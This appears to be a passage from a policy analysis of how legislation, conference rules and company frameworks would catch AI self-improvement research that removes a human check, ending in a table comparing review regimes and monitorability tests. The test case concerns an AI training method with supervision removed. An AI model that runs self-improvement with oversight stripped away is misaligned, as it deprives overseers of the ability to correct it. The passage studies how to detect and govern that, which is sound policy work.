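Severe penalties might make teams less open about the relevant research. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a careful lawyer would tell the team not to describe its method as "self-improving", and perhaps not to publish it at all. A conference rule poses a similar but milder risk, because a company that dislikes the question about missing checks can stop submitting papers.

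The bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies support it, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Roll Call reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, which he called "a really important priority" for the new Congress, according to Reason. A narrower bill would depend even more on a clear definition.

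### Results for the test case

| Kind of review | Does the test case trigger it? | Stage | Strongest requirement | Would it find the missing check? | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Society Review | Yes, if a participating grant pays for the method | Before funding | Changes to the plan before the money arrives | Possibly, if a panel member asks | Researchers' own reports, small sample |
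| X-risk sheet | No; written for safety papers | Any | None | Only partly, and one question rewards the removal of supervision | None found |
| Question on missing checks | Yes | Submission | A human reading before publication | Probably, if authors answer honestly | Proposal; indirect evidence that specific prompts help |
| Harm-suggesting tool | Only if the team uses it | Any | None | Unclear without a specific question | Helps people identify harms in applications |
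| Monitorability test | Only if someone requires it | After training | Published results, before and after | No, unless it tests the whole routine | Works in experiments; proposal as a requirement |
| Company frameworks | Pilot no, flagship perhaps | Development or deployment | Safeguards or a delay | Unlikely, because they test the finished model | Stricter protections for some models |
| EU AI Act | Pilot no, flagship probably | Around release | Evaluation and risk reduction | Possibly, from the training documents | None found for this risk |
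| California's law | Pilot no, flagship only above 10^26 operations | Internal use and release | Published framework and incident reports | Only if the company discusses it or something goes wrong | None found for this risk |
| Proposed superintelligence ban | Flagship yes, pilot arguably | From development onward | A halt, with criminal penalties | It might stop the method without identifying the missing check | Proposal |
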